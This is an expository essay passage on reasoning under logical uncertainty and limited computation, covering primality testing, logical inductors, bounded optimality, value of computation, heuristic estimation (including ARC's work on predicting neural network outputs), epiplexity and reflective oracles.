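Before anyone sees the number, this uncertainty is empirical, because nobody knows which number the computer picked. Once the number is on the screen, its digits determine whether it is prime. A coherent reasoner would immediately assign a probability of 0 or 1 to its being prime, but a person has no reason to change their estimate from 1 in 230 until they do some arithmetic.

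The Miller–Rabin test takes little computation to test whether a number N is prime. It picks a random whole number *a* between 1 and N − 1, halves N − 1 until the result is odd, raises *a* to that power, and takes the remainder after dividing by N. It then squares the remainder and takes the new remainder after dividing by N, repeating this step one time fewer than the number of halvings. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1.

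For N = 13, halving 12 twice gives 3. With a = 2, the first remainder is 2³ = 8. Its square is 64, which leaves a remainder of 12, so 13 passes. For N = 15, halving 14 once gives 7. The remainder of 2⁷ = 128 is 8, which is neither 1 nor 14, so the test shows that 15 can't be prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

A prime always passes, and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that N is prime by at least four.

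| Rounds passed | Odds that N is prime, at least | Probability, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 229 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 to 229 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 256 to 229 | 53% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 229 | 82% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 229 | 99.98% |

Ten rounds take a small fraction of a second. They raised the probability that the number is prime from below half a per cent to above 99.9 per cent, although nothing came from outside the computer except the random draws used to choose a. A slower program could then prove that the number is prime, removing the remaining doubt.

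The starting figure is the weakest part of the calculation. If a stranger supplied the number and might have chosen it to mislead, 1 in 230 could be far too high. Someone who started at one in a billion would reach only about 0.1 per cent after ten rounds, but odds of better than a million to one in favour after 25. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and finds a similar element of judgement in "semi-rigorous proofs". The mathematician Doron Zeilberger uses this term for arguments that make a claim very probable without fully proving it.

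### Letting probabilities change with thought

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that thinking alone can change a probability. A chess player, for example, may become more confident of winning just by thinking about the position, before any piece moves. On Good's view, reasoners should respect the logical relations they have noticed so far and revise their probabilities when they notice another. Coherence remains a goal, but reasoners are not required to have reached it at any given moment.

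In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber objects that such repairs are too loosely defined. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 40 per cent, and give 30 per cent to the hypothesis and a certain observation both being true. You then discover that the hypothesis implies the observation, so the two probabilities must be equal. You could lower the first to 30, raise the second to 40, or move both to 50. The proposal doesn't specify whether your confidence in the hypothesis should fall, stay the same or rise.

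Ian Hacking changed the axioms instead. His 1967 paper, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, starts from a difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage had raised. Anyone who bets on a remote digit of pi has to compute that digit to obey the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

Hacking required people to be certain only of the logical truths they know. He also denied that people automatically know what follows from their knowledge. Someone can know A and know that A implies B without having inferred B. Likewise, he applied the rule that the probabilities of incompatible claims add up only when the person knows the claims are incompatible.

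This describes real people much better, and it allows them to learn by thinking. But Garber objects that tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge leaves little of the mathematical structure that makes probability useful. It also relies on knowledge, which philosophers find hard to define.

### Old evidence and small problems

Garber wanted to explain how evidence that scientists already know can support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in his new theory of gravity after showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But on the usual definition, set out in Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence confirms a theory only if the theory is more probable given the evidence than it was before. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that evidence a person is already certain of can't meet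 this condition, because conditioning on something with a probability of 1 changes nothing.

Garber answers that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that his theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he wrote the theory down. Good's proposal doesn't help here, because if the drift is already certain, its probability given the theory is already 1, and discovering the implication doesn't change that probability.

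Garber therefore treats "the theory implies the drift" as a single sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining". He compares the result to a pocket calculator that handles one problem at a time, rather than a robot scientist whose language covers everything. The possible states of the world are then all the combinations of true and false for the sentences in use. In some of these the theory doesn't imply the drift, so a person can give the implication a probability of 30 per cent without being incoherent.

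He adds one condition to make the new sentences behave like implications. Any state in which A and "A implies B" are true but B is false must have a probability of 0. He proves that some probability assignments meet this condition and still give every such implication a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except an implication from a tautology to a contradiction, which must get 0.

In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gives a similar example. You are 50 per cent sure of a formula you have derived for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend tells you that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of the ring, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this check, its total chance of passing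 was 60 per cent. Your confidence should rise to 50 divided by 60, or about 83 per cent.

Garber's approach keeps all the ordinary rules, including the rule for updating, and the primality calculation fits it well. But the approach allows almost any starting probability for an implication. Learning that a theory implies the evidence raises confidence in the theory only if the implication seemed more likely assuming the theory was true, and Garber's rules don't ensure this. His reasoner must also recognise every tautology built from the sentences in use, which is as hard as solving SAT.

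*Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (Gaifman, 2004) requires a person to be coherent only about the sentences under consideration, and only with respect to a limited set of deductions. The person therefore doesn't have to recognise every tautology. But probabilities then depend on context, so a sentence's probability may change when the person considers a larger problem that includes it.

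### Probabilities for every sentence

Other researchers wanted one assignment of probabilities that covers every sentence of a rich logical language. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and three co-authors listed the properties such an assignment should have and proved that some assignments have all of them.

One of these properties is that observations can confirm a general claim such as "all ravens are black". This requires the claim to start with a probability above zero. If the probability that the first n ravens are all black also falls towards the claim's probability as n grows, a condition named after Gaifman, then seeing enough black ravens makes the claim nearly certain. For example, if the claim starts at 1 per cent and the probability that the first n ravens are all black is 1.01 per cent, seeing n black ravens raises the claim's probability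 to about 99 per cent.

In arithmetic, however, this condition requires even more than logical omniscience. It is not known whether Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, ever halts. Suppose it never does. For each number of steps, arithmetic can prove that the machine hasn't halted by then, so each of these claims has probability 1. Gaifman's condition then requires "Antihydra never halts" to have probability 1 too, even if no proof exists. Applied to every sentence of arithmetic, the condition requires probability 1 for every true sentence. No program can compute such an assignment, or even produce estimates that converge to it.

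In 2012, Abram Demski proposed a way to assign probabilities to logical sentences that a program can approximate. *Inductive Coherence* uses a version that starts with axioms and runs randomly chosen programs, favouring short ones. It treats their outputs as claims about which sentences are true and keeps only those consistent with everything accepted so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process eventually accepts it. No program can check consistency perfectly, but a program can search for contradictions for longer and longer, and its estimates converge to these probabilities.

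This solution is weak because it guarantees nothing about the probabilities a program gives before it has calculated the answer, which is when they are useful. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could give a claim about a digit of pi any probability until it had calculated the digit, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

They therefore require more. If a fast program prints three sentences each day, exactly one of which is provably true, the probabilities given to each day's three sentences must get ever closer to adding up to 1 as the days go by. This must hold even if the proofs are far too long to find in time.

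This rule has other good consequences. Suppose a fast program prints two provably equivalent sentences, A and B, each day. Exactly one of A, "not A" and a plain contradiction is true, so the sum of their probabilities must approach 1 over time. The same goes for B, "not A" and the contradiction. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that A and B must end up with nearly the same probability, perhaps long before anyone could prove them equivalent.

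Garrabrant and colleagues show that a program can meet this standard. But the guarantees still hold only in the long run, and the definition covers logical relations between sentences, not frequencies. It doesn't require the program to give a remote digit of pi a one in ten probability of being a 7, even though about a tenth of the known digits are 7s.

### Is omniscience an ideal or a mistake?

Philosophers disagree about whether a thinker who isn't logically omniscient is doing anything wrong. David Christensen, who defends logical omniscience as an ideal, argues that a standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it. Similarly, a chess move that throws away a win is a mistake even if the refutation is too long for any player to have found.

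Declan Smithies similarly argues that someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already has all the information needed to settle any theorem that follows from them. If they remain unsure, they lack reasoning rather than evidence. Smithies treats certainty about such theorems as an ideal, separate from ordinary reasonableness, so a person can fall short of it without deserving blame.

An unreachable ideal is of little use unless getting closer to it brings some benefit. Julia Staffel has studied when it does. Someone who gives a 60 per cent probability to rain and 60 per cent to no rain would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it doesn't, and would be sure to lose 20 cents. At 52 per cent for each, they would lose only 4 cents.

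Guesses about the digit of pi can be scored in a similar way. One common measure squares the gap between each digit's probability and its true value (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the others) and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. An omniscient reasoner scores 0. A cautious person who gives each digit a probability of one in ten scores 0.9, which is closer to the ideal than the score of 2 for someone certain of a wrong digit.

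But only somebody who already knows the digit can calculate these scores, so although they are useful for grading guesses, they are little help to the person guessing. They also give a perfect score to a lucky guesser who is certain of a 7 for no reason and happens to be right. Defenders of the ideal can fairly reply that it also requires good grounds for each belief, but they then concede that coherence is only part of good reasoning.

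Christopher Cherniak, who thinks logical omniscience is the wrong standard, gave an example of how much computation it would take. Using a truth table to check whether 138 independent sentences are consistent means going through 2¹³⁸ rows. Even a machine that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe. Programs usually do far better than truth tables, but a logically omniscient reasoner would have to solve even the hardest cases.

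Gilbert Harman objected that logic describes what follows from what, not what people should believe. If your beliefs imply something absurd, you should often drop one of them instead of accepting the absurdity. He also noted that a person who met the ideal might need to store about a billion probabilities to be ready to update on any combination of 30 possible pieces of evidence. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more basic storage problem. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world, but an agent that is part of the world is too small to store even one.

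Garber thought it absurd to treat logical ignorance as a special failing. To him, not knowing the smallest prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. A defender of the ideal would answer that anyone can work out the prime, which is 1,000,003, by reasoning alone. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that working out the answer is always worth the effort.

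### Betting against someone who can calculate

The best-known argument for coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In it, a person's probability for a claim is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The two rain tickets are an example of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Anyone whose probabilities break the rules would accept such a set of bets, and the argument's conclusion is that breaking the rules is therefore irrational.

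Suppose a bettor gives each possible value of a certain digit of pi a probability of one in ten, and the digit is 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy a ticket on 7 from the bettor for 10 cents and collect a dollar. The bettor loses 90 cents in every possible world, because the digit is the same in all of them. By the standard argument, the bettor is as irrational as the person who bought both rain tickets.

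According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells thought this test was implausibly strong because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks. The bettor is like someone who bets on a coin toss against a person who has already seen the coin, and loses because the other side knows more. But with the rain tickets, the bookmaker didn't need to know anything about the weather.

A defender of omniscience can reply that someone who has seen the coin has evidence the bettor lacks, while the bookmaker who calculated the digit does not, so the bettor could have foreseen the loss by thinking. How convincing this is depends on how much thinking it would have taken. A laptop can calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi in about a second, so anyone who stakes a month's salary on it without checking is foolish. Yuan's example is the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody has the computing power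 to find, so one in ten is a sensible price for a bet on it and no bookmaker can take advantage. Both bettors break the rules of probability in the same way, so incoherence can't be what makes the first one foolish.

The same goes for someone who fails to recognize a hard theorem. Suppose that in 2020 a computer scientist had bet on the Exponential Time Hypothesis at nine to one. If the 2026 refutation is correct, that bet would lose in every possible world. But no bookmaker could have known that, and decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm were good evidence for the hypothesis. Calling this bettor irrational would put a careful expert in the same category as someone who never looked at the evidence.

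Some prices are foolish no matter how hard the underlying problem is. A person who gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 30 per cent would pay $3 for a full set of tickets that is sure to return $1. Anyone can spot this mistake by adding the ten probabilities, without knowing anything about pi.

A good test should fail this person and pass the computer scientist. Under Hacking's test, a bettor fails if a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor could guarantee a profit. The computer scientist passes, but the test is too lenient, because someone who never bothered to add up the ten prices also passes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the bookmaker's computing time instead of the bookmaker's knowledge. Under its test, a bettor fails if some fast betting strategy with bounded losses could win an unlimited amount.

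## Estimating and deciding within a fixed computing budget

Garrabrant and colleagues call a program that passes their betting test a logical inductor. It revises its probabilities for logical sentences day by day as it calculates, but that is all it does. A bounded agent also has to choose actions and decide when to stop calculating.

Suppose someone offers you either 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is a 1. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this choice to show where standard decision theory fails. Under that theory, the only rational choice is to calculate the digit and take the ticket if it is a 1. Nobody has the computing power to do that. Taking the 60 cents seems sensible, and a theory for bounded agents should be able to explain why.

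### The best program for a machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that theorists should look for the best program instead of the best action. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose every game on time.

Their standard, bounded optimality, starts with a machine M and a set of environments E, each with a probability. Every program l that M can run has an expected score V(l, M, E), which depends on how the program behaves in these environments, including any delays while it calculates. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for M has a higher expected score.

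A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Some of these programs play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Bounded optimality, unlike perfect play, is therefore always possible.

Russell and Subramanian also show how to find the best program in some simple cases, such as that of a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three methods for reading an address. The quick one takes 2 seconds and scores 0.2 points on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has.

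The slow method finishes in time on only 30 per cent of letters, so using it alone earns 0.21 points per letter. Running the quick method and then the medium one earns 0.25, because the machine has only the quick answer for half the letters and the medium answer for 30 per cent. But if the deadline were fixed at 8 seconds, the slow method alone would be best.

An agent may lose little by not knowing its deadline. Suppose a method gives better answers with more time but needs to know in advance how long it has. The agent can run it for 1 second, then start again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the latest answer. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run took more than a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would do at least as well as one that knew the deadline and used the original machine. Russell and Subramanian use such schedules to build programs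 that match the best program, whatever the deadline, when run on a machine faster by a constant factor.

Bounded optimality helps much less with the ticket on pi. If the digit is a 1, the best program for this one choice takes the ticket without calculating anything, and if it is a 0, the best program takes the 60 cents. Only someone who already knows the digit can tell which program is best. Oesterheld and colleagues object more generally that this standard moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who usually can't find the best program either. A designer can still compare a few programs by testing them on many typical cases, as chess programmers do.

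### The value of another calculation

In the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied metareasoning, which means reasoning about what to calculate and for how long. They treated a calculation as an action with benefits and costs. The value of a calculation C is

VOC(C) = E[U(best action after C) − U(best action now)] − cost of C

Here U is how good an action is, judged once the result of C is known, and E is the average over the possible results of C. "Best" means best according to the agent's estimates at the time.

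For example, a shipping firm can load a cargo in two ways. Plan A saves $1,000. The firm roughly estimates that plan B saves $800, but a ten-minute simulation would show whether it saves $400 or $1,200, which are equally likely. If the result is $1,200, the firm switches to B and gains $200. If it is $400, the firm keeps plan A and gains nothing. The simulation is therefore worth $100 on average, before the cost of delay. If each minute of delay costs $3, the firm should run the simulation, for an expected net gain of $70. If each minute costs $15, the delay would cost $150, so the firm should use plan A immediately.

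Now suppose the simulation could only show that B saves either $700 or $900. The firm is still uncertain about B, but the simulation is worth nothing because neither result would change the firm's choice.

Programs often apply the formula to one calculation at a time, which can make them stop too early. Suppose A saves $1,000 and B saves $800, plus or minus $150 depending on one calculation and plus or minus another $150 depending on a second. Neither calculation alone can raise the estimate for B above $950, so each has no value by itself. Together they have a one in four chance of showing that B saves $1,100, which is $100 more than A, so the pair is worth $25 before costs.

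Using the formula also takes time, because the firm has to estimate how likely the simulation is to favour plan B. It could first consider whether that estimate is worth the effort, then whether considering that is worth the effort, and so on. Even without this regress, Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best series of calculations is often harder than the original decision.

The regress stops if the agent follows some rule without deliberating about it. For example, a chess program might search longer whenever its two best moves look almost equally good. This rule takes almost no computation to apply, and a programmer can adjust it over thousands of games. The economist Herbert Simon studied another rule, satisficing, which is to stop searching at the first option that is good enough. No such rule makes the best decision every time, so a designer should judge it by its average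 results, which amounts to looking for a bounded-optimal program. To set the rule well, the designer has to measure how much the answers improve with more computing time.

### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard for agents that face a long series of choices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each round, every hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

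A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher than its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

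Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward, whose size varies, and a reward equal to a binary digit of pi that is too remote for the agent to predict. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed reward and promises exactly that amount. Its promise is always accurate, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the guaranteed reward. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If half the digits in its tests are 1s, the average reward is 0.5, which is more than it promised, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same reasoning works for any number below 0.5.

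Because the agent's estimates can't stay above its rewards, it has to earn at least 0.5 or the sure payment, whichever is larger. To do this, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it must take the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5.

A theorem extends this to other pseudorandom lotteries, whose payoffs follow from a fixed calculation but look random. Suppose the payoffs should average some easily calculated amount, and no rule that runs within the agent's time limit can pick rounds in advance that have a different average. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. The payoffs must be unpredictable to the agent because it chooses when to test each hypothesis. If it could predict the digits of pi, it could test the second hypothesis only when the digit was 0 and reject it unfairly. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable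 in this sense, though they appear to be.

A program can meet the standard by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its budget. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but a small regular allowance eventually lets them bid again.

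The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could run a copy of the agent, recommend an option that the agent wasn't going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, and getting close to it can take an extremely large number of rounds. In an example from the proof, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The hundredth hypothesis would need about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds to save enough to match a rival that always bids 0.5. If the allowance were 1/(√n × i²) instead, this would take about 6 million rounds and the theorem would still hold. But a list of all fast programs has far more than a hundred entries, and the theory doesn't determine which allowance schedule is best.

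An agent can meet this standard and still take the ticket on pi today, because the standard applies only to the agent's long-run average. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes a related problem, which is that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often make good estimates without first learning from a long series of bets. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a rule behind many of these estimates. When mathematicians know of nothing that connects two events, they treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. If they later find an argument that connects the events, they revise the estimate.

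Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many, but estimating how common they are is easy. By the prime number theorem, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln x)² if whether one is prime is independent of whether the other is. Summing this over every x up to a billion gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs.

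However, x and x + 2 aren't quite independent. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which makes both more likely to be prime. But if x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. The estimate therefore needs a correction for each small prime.

| Prime | Chance that it divides neither number, if independent | Actual chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 |
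| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 |

These three corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.41, and the corrections for larger primes bring the factor down to about 1.32. The new estimate is about 3,425,000 pairs. The actual number below a billion is 3,424,506.

The presumption can also fail badly. It gives the same first estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that a probability from this method allows for chance but not for unnoticed connections.

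Christiano and colleagues want to turn the method into a program called a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. The estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and a proof that a quantity is positive should prevent a negative estimate. Repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that meets all their conditions, and the best one they could design sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

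Multiplying probabilities at every step can give the wrong estimate. In a small circuit with three random on-off inputs, treating all the parts as independent gives a 47 per cent chance that the output is on. The real chance is 25 per cent, because two parts share an input.

Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best guess for their total is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the total is −1, and the proof has moved the guess further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can use this to mislead people.

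A logical inductor could learn to rely on arguments like the one about twin primes, but only after similar arguments had succeeded, whereas a good heuristic estimator would use the argument straight away. Christiano and colleagues sampled a Wikipedia list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of them. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since nobody has a precise test for which heuristic arguments are valid.

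### Deciding about the ticket

No known argument favours a 1 over a 0 in position 10¹⁰⁰ of pi, so under the presumption of independence the probability of a 1 is one half and the ticket is worth 50 cents. Calculating the digit first would gain you an extra 40 cents half the time, so the calculation is worth 20 cents before costs. It would cost far more than that, so taking the 60 cents is the better choice.

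Heuristic estimation and the value-of-computation formula can help with a single decision before a deadline. Neither is guaranteed to work, because the estimate may leave out a connection and the formula relies on rough probabilities. Bounded optimality helps when a designer can test programs in advance on similar cases. Bounded inductive rationality gives no guarantee for any particular date, although an agent with few hypotheses and many rounds might learn quickly in practice.

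### Predicting a neural network without running it

Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC hopes to use heuristic estimates to find out how often an AI system would behave disastrously. If this happened once in a trillion uses, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. ARC's later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

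In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, according to *Competing with sampling*. Its researchers conjecture that analysing how a calculation works can always do at least as well as sampling its outputs. They call this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with a question about the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are like the ones checked. A heuristic estimator based on the presumption that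 the scores are unrelated uses an average of 0 for the unchecked numbers, so it divides the checked numbers' total score of 40 by about a billion and gets almost exactly 0. The true average is within 0.0001 of 0, so the heuristic estimate is much closer.

ARC's strongest published result is about neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network when its inputs follow a bell curve. The method starts with the averages of the inputs and how they vary together, then calculates the same statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. For more precision, it also tracks cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Leaving out the higher cumulants is a form of presuming independence.

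With n neurons in each layer, sampling needs about n²/ε² steps to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs only about n/ε² steps if ε is no larger than about 1/n. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and a simple type of neuron. They also tested the method on networks of a commonly used kind, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms.

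Random weights make the problem much easier. Training creates connections between weights, so an estimator that assumes they are independent will be wrong. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, methods that use a model's internals have beaten simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs in small trained language models. But *A Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to give an estimator the structure it needs.

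Cryptography may make analysing a network harder still. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast algorithm could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were like this, no fast analysis of them would reveal more than running the network. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as it appears during training. ARC also has to handle real inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot, which don't follow a known bell curve. Its results show that analysis can beat sampling when the mathematics is favourable, but they don't yet show that analysis can estimate the risk from a large trained system.

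### Information for a limited observer

How random something looks depends on how much computation the observer can do. A pseudorandom generator might stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a sequence of a million bits. The seed determines the whole sequence, so the sequence has at most 256 bits of entropy, Claude Shannon's standard measure of information. But if the generator is secure, an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't know the seed can't distinguish the sequence from a million coin tosses.

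Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures that take the observer's limits into account. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each one, they add the length of the program in bits to the average number of bits needed to record the data using its probabilities. They then choose the program P* with the lowest total:

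|P*| + E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The first term, epiplexity, is the length of the program. It measures the structure that the observer can find in the data X. The second term, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random.

A repeating sequence such as 010101 has almost no entropy or epiplexity. A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost the same as coin tosses to any polynomial-time observer. Secure generators exist only if one-way functions do, so this result would not apply in the first three of Impagliazzo's five worlds, which have no one-way functions.

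Shannon's theory also includes the data-processing inequality. If you learn about something only through some data, no calculation on the data can increase the information you have about it. But a calculation can make that information usable. For example, the product of two 1,024-bit primes determines both primes, so by Shannon's measure, finding them adds no information. However, someone who can't factor the product still doesn't know the primes, and learning them could let that person read a secret message.

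Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned, without studying human games, to play board games better than people. The rules and the learning method are short, and together with a random seed they determine the final network. An ideal reasoner could work out the whole network from them, but a bounded agent gains a great deal from receiving the trained network because training it took an enormous amount of computation.

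An observer with limited computing power may find structure that an unlimited one wouldn't need. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which squares on a grid are on or off at each step. Patterns called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. An unlimited observer could predict every square by running the rules. A limited observer can do better by learning how gliders and other objects behave than by trying to run the rules, and the program for this may be longer than the rules.

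The theory is less complete than these examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they guarantee is only logarithmic, which means a fixed amount each time the data doubles in length. Their evidence that real data contain much more structure comes from measuring how quickly neural networks improve during training. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

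In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) agree that computation can make more of the available information accessible, but stress that the data-processing inequality still limits how much is available. Playing against itself can teach AlphaZero strong openings, but not which opening tomorrow's opponent prefers.

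## Reasoning about oneself and about equal or stronger reasoners

A faster computer can work out more digits of pi, because the digits don't change when the computer improves. But when it predicts its own future decisions, or those of a rival that has also upgraded its hardware, the calculation it has to predict grows along with its own computing power.

AIXI avoids this problem because it isn't part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. A real agent is part of its world. In general, it would need all its memory just to record that memory's current state, which would leave no room to describe the rest of the world or to store a program that analyses the record. Adding memory doesn't help, because the agent then has more memory to describe.

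A program can contain its own complete source code, which may be short, but this doesn't by itself give it a prediction of what it will do. If an agent tries to predict its next decision by simulating itself, the simulated agent starts simulating itself too, and the process never reaches a decision.

Shortcuts don't always make accurate prediction possible either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road while the builders read the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map can be right, however long the mapmaker thinks. Likewise, an agent that does the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do makes every such prediction false.

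### Two agents that predict each other

Suppose two firms can each open a shop in East Town or West Town, and each wants to avoid the other. Both run the same deterministic program on the same information. The program predicts where the rival will go and picks the other town. Since both copies give the same output, both firms choose the same town and both predictions are wrong.

The firms could avoid this by running different programs, since they can both be right if one goes east and the other west. In matching pennies, no choice of programs lets both players predict correctly and act on their predictions. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. If both acted on correct predictions, the choices would have to match and differ at the same time.

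Two players can't both simulate each other to the end, for a related reason. Each would need at least as many steps as the other, plus a few to act on the result, which is impossible. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that if two players try this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

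A player with a thousand times as much computing power as its opponent might be able to win every round by simulating it, if it knew the opponent's code and inputs. The advantage disappears if the opponent also becomes a thousand times faster. Even a very weak player can protect itself by tossing a fair coin, because an opponent that can't see the coin will win only half the rounds on average.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

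Game theorists usually deal with this regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. But assuming an equilibrium doesn't explain how players who start out uncertain about each other would come to play that way.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier. The oracle takes a program that may use random numbers, an input and a probability p, and is asked whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if the program outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p. It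 may answer at random if the probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, or if it is below p but the chance that the program never halts is large enough to make up the difference.

This freedom to answer at random prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

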